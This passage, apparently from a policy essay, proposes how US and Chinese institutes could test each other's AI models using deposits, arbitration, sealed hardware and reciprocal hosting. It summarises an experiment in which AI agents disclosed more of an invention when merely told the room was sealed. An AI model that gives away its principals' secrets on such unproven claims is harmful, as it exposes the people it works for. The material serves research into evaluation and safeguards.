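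4. Only five fields leave the room: the fingerprint, the number of tasks run, how often the model stopped, how often it carried on, and how many runs were invalid. Both governments and the developer receive them at the same moment, and any of them may publish. This replaces prepublication review and redaction. The developer has nothing to cut, and it cannot suppress a bad result. The two sides must define an invalid run in advance, because a dispute over counting could change the result as much as it did in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

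5. Both governments consent in writing before anyone travels. Washington issues a licence or confirms that the test needs none, and Beijing confirms that Lena may take part and will not have to report more than the five fields. A developer working with METR can usually do without such letters, because its own government has no objection to the test. The consent should last until the test ends, since Washington showed in June that it could halt foreign access overnight. Each government also promises to compensate its own developer for a leak, as American law already does for chemical inspections.

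6. Each government deposits $20 million with a bank in the host country and loses it if its evaluators break the agreement. The deposit does the work of court-ordered damages. Each government waives immunity for that one account, which a finance ministry should find easier to accept than a general waiver. CAISI would need Congress to provide the money.

7. Three arbitrators take the place of the court. Each government picks one, and those two pick the third. The host keeps the full answers sealed for 60 days in case the arbitrators need them, then deletes them. The arbitrators decide whether a breach is more likely than not, and their only power is over the deposits. That also gives CAISI the maximum award that federal law requires it to state.

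None of these steps replaces reputation, which the two sides would have to build over several rounds of testing. They should schedule the second round before the first begins, since people cheat more when they know a round is the last.

The first test would mainly show whether the procedure works: whether the licences arrive, whether the host's software can handle the test, and whether both governments accept a numerical result that one of them dislikes. It would reveal little about the model, and a Chinese institute could learn some of that by opening a customer account under a false name. It would also provide little evidence of whether either government would keep to the arrangement when it had much more to gain by breaking it.

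### What a $20 million deposit can protect

In the earlier calculation, a developer that had detected a breach by a foreign state might have only a 2% chance of collecting a penalty. A deposit mostly solves that problem because the state has already handed over the money. If the host has a 50% chance of detecting a breach, and the arbitrators always take the deposit when it does, an institute that cheats can expect to lose 0.5 × $20 million, or $10 million.

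| Gain from a breach | Expected loss of deposit | Expected result of cheating | Deposit needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $10 million | Loss of $5 million | More than $10 million |
| $5 billion | $10 million | Gain of $4.99 billion | More than $10 billion |

The deposit would still deter the $5 million breach if the arbitrators left almost half of the detected breaches unpunished, or if the chance of detection fell to just above 25%. It would do almost nothing to deter a breach worth $5 billion, because even if the host detected every breach, the institute would lose only $20 million to gain 250 times as much.

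The deposit therefore works only if the rest of the agreement keeps the possible gain from breaking it small. A $5 million deposit is plausible when the model is already on sale, the tasks are dull and the answers stay in a sealed room. A training method for an unreleased model might be worth billions, and no safety institute could deposit $10 billion for a two-week test. If the governments moved on to unreleased models, they would have to keep such methods out of the room.

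Deposits also create a risk of false accusations. If the arbitrators wrongly find a breach in 5% of honest tests, an honest institute loses an average of $1 million per test. Cheating then costs it only $9 million more than honesty, which is still enough to deter a $5 million breach. But if the developer received the forfeited money, it could profit from making an accusation. Giving the money to a charity in the host country would be safer, and the developer could claim compensation from its own government.

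### Sealed computing and NDAI agreements

The weakest part of this plan is that Lena cannot forget what she learns. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting software examine the secret instead, because a program can delete what it has learned.

In an old economics problem, an inventor wants an investor's money, but the investor won't pay without knowing the idea and, after hearing it, might use it without paying. The inventor therefore keeps quiet, and a deal that would have helped both never happens. A developer facing a foreign evaluator has much the same problem.

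The proposed solution uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read what happens inside. The inventor and the investor each send in an AI agent, and the two agents negotiate there. If they reach a deal, only the final agreement comes out. If they don't, the program deletes everything. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed proof of which program is running, so both sides can check in advance that the program will delete the secret.

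In Stephenson and colleagues' mathematical model, the inventor can then safely reveal everything. If the secret is worth more than the hardware can protect, the inventor should reveal only part of it, which is still better for both sides than revealing nothing. The AI agents may make mistakes, such as paying too much, but spending caps and minimum terms for accepting a deal preserve most of the benefit.

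A model test could work similarly. Lena's institute would send a testing agent into the sealed environment to question the model and score its answers. Only the five fields would leave the environment.

The theory assumes that the agents know when they can speak freely. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, began to doubt this after an earlier trial with Diplomacy, a board game about negotiating alliances. They had expected AI players to form more alliances when negotiating in a sealed environment, but the players formed fewer and weaker ones.

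Bottazzi and Park then ran a simpler experiment with ten AI models. Each model acted as an inventor's agent and answered a question from a potential buyer. They tested every model on ten inventions with four descriptions of the surroundings, running each combination five times, for 2,000 runs in all. Another model scored how much of the invention each answer gave away, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

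| What the agent was told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| The environment is not sealed | 0.303 |
| The environment is sealed, with no proof | 0.445 |
| The environment is sealed, and the attestation passed | 0.468 |
| The environment is sealed, but the attestation failed | 0.091 |

All ten models disclosed less after a failed attestation than after the unproved claim alone. With a successful attestation, seven models disclosed more, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose score rose from 0.237 to 0.640. Three disclosed less, and the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell by about 71%. The unproved claim alone raised average disclosure by almost half. This is more worrying for a developer, because a dishonest host might get an agent to disclose information just by telling it that the room was sealed.

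The environment in the experiment was not sealed and the attestations were fake, so the results show how models respond to such messages but not how well the technology works. Bottazzi and Park also assume that an agent discloses more because it feels safer, but it may simply have read its instructions differently. Newer models may respond better, but the two sides need not rely on an AI agent's judgment. Ordinary software outside the environment can check the attestation and keep the agent out if the check fails.

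### Trusting the machine, the test and the host

Sealed hardware requires trust in the chip instead of the evaluator. American companies design most of the leading processors with this feature, so a Chinese official could reasonably suspect a backdoor. The seals can also be broken. In October 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's sealed environments with equipment costing less than $1,000. A government that hosted a test would have physical access to the server and far more money.

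Simpler hardware may be easier to trust. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme in which data centres would install narrow-purpose devices built only for verification, and both countries would check a shared data centre that could run computations without exposing the private data. The Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, offers a useful precedent because the observed country could inspect the aircraft first or insist on supplying its own. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021, but the inspection rule would suit computers too. Until such equipment exists, the modest test can go ahead without sealed hardware, because the model is already on sale and a leak would do little harm. A test of an unreleased model is harder to justify on hardware that either side could secretly open.

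Critics can also object that sharing a good test helps others build the ability it tests for. Sheehan accepts that working out how to test for a dangerous ability is sometimes close to working out how to build it. The tasks also reveal what the evaluator's government is worried about. Sheehan would share only methods that improve safety much more than ability, such as one that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, and would otherwise discuss only broad approaches. That rule is sensible but hard to apply, because nobody can yet measure safety or ability so precisely. A test of whether a model stops on command easily meets it, but a test of whether a model can design a pathogen probably doesn't. The governments would therefore learn least about the dangers that worry them most, and each would have to keep testing for those at home.

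A neutral host such as Singapore may not stay neutral, because it trades heavily with both countries and needs American chips. Washington could threaten to cut off the host institute's access to technology, much as it did to Huawei's testing centre in Britain, and Beijing could threaten Singapore's exporters. Either government might also quietly ask the host for a copy of the logs.

The agreement can limit what such pressure would achieve. The host would run the room but have no say over the deposits, which could be held by a bank in another country. The host could store the logs encrypted, with the key split between the two governments so that neither could read them alone. These precautions would make it harder to rig the result secretly, though a large state could still shut down the test.

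The two countries could also test each other's models without a third-country host. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site. Bucknall and colleagues credit such work with helping to advance arms control agreements. Each side hosted the other within a few weeks, so each could expect to be treated as it had treated the other. In an AI version, Lena would test the American model in California while a CAISI scientist tested the Chinese one in Beijing. This would cost less than a third-country test and put less pressure on Singapore, but Lena would be working on the developer's computers, and the CAISI scientist would be subject to China's Counter-Espionage Law.
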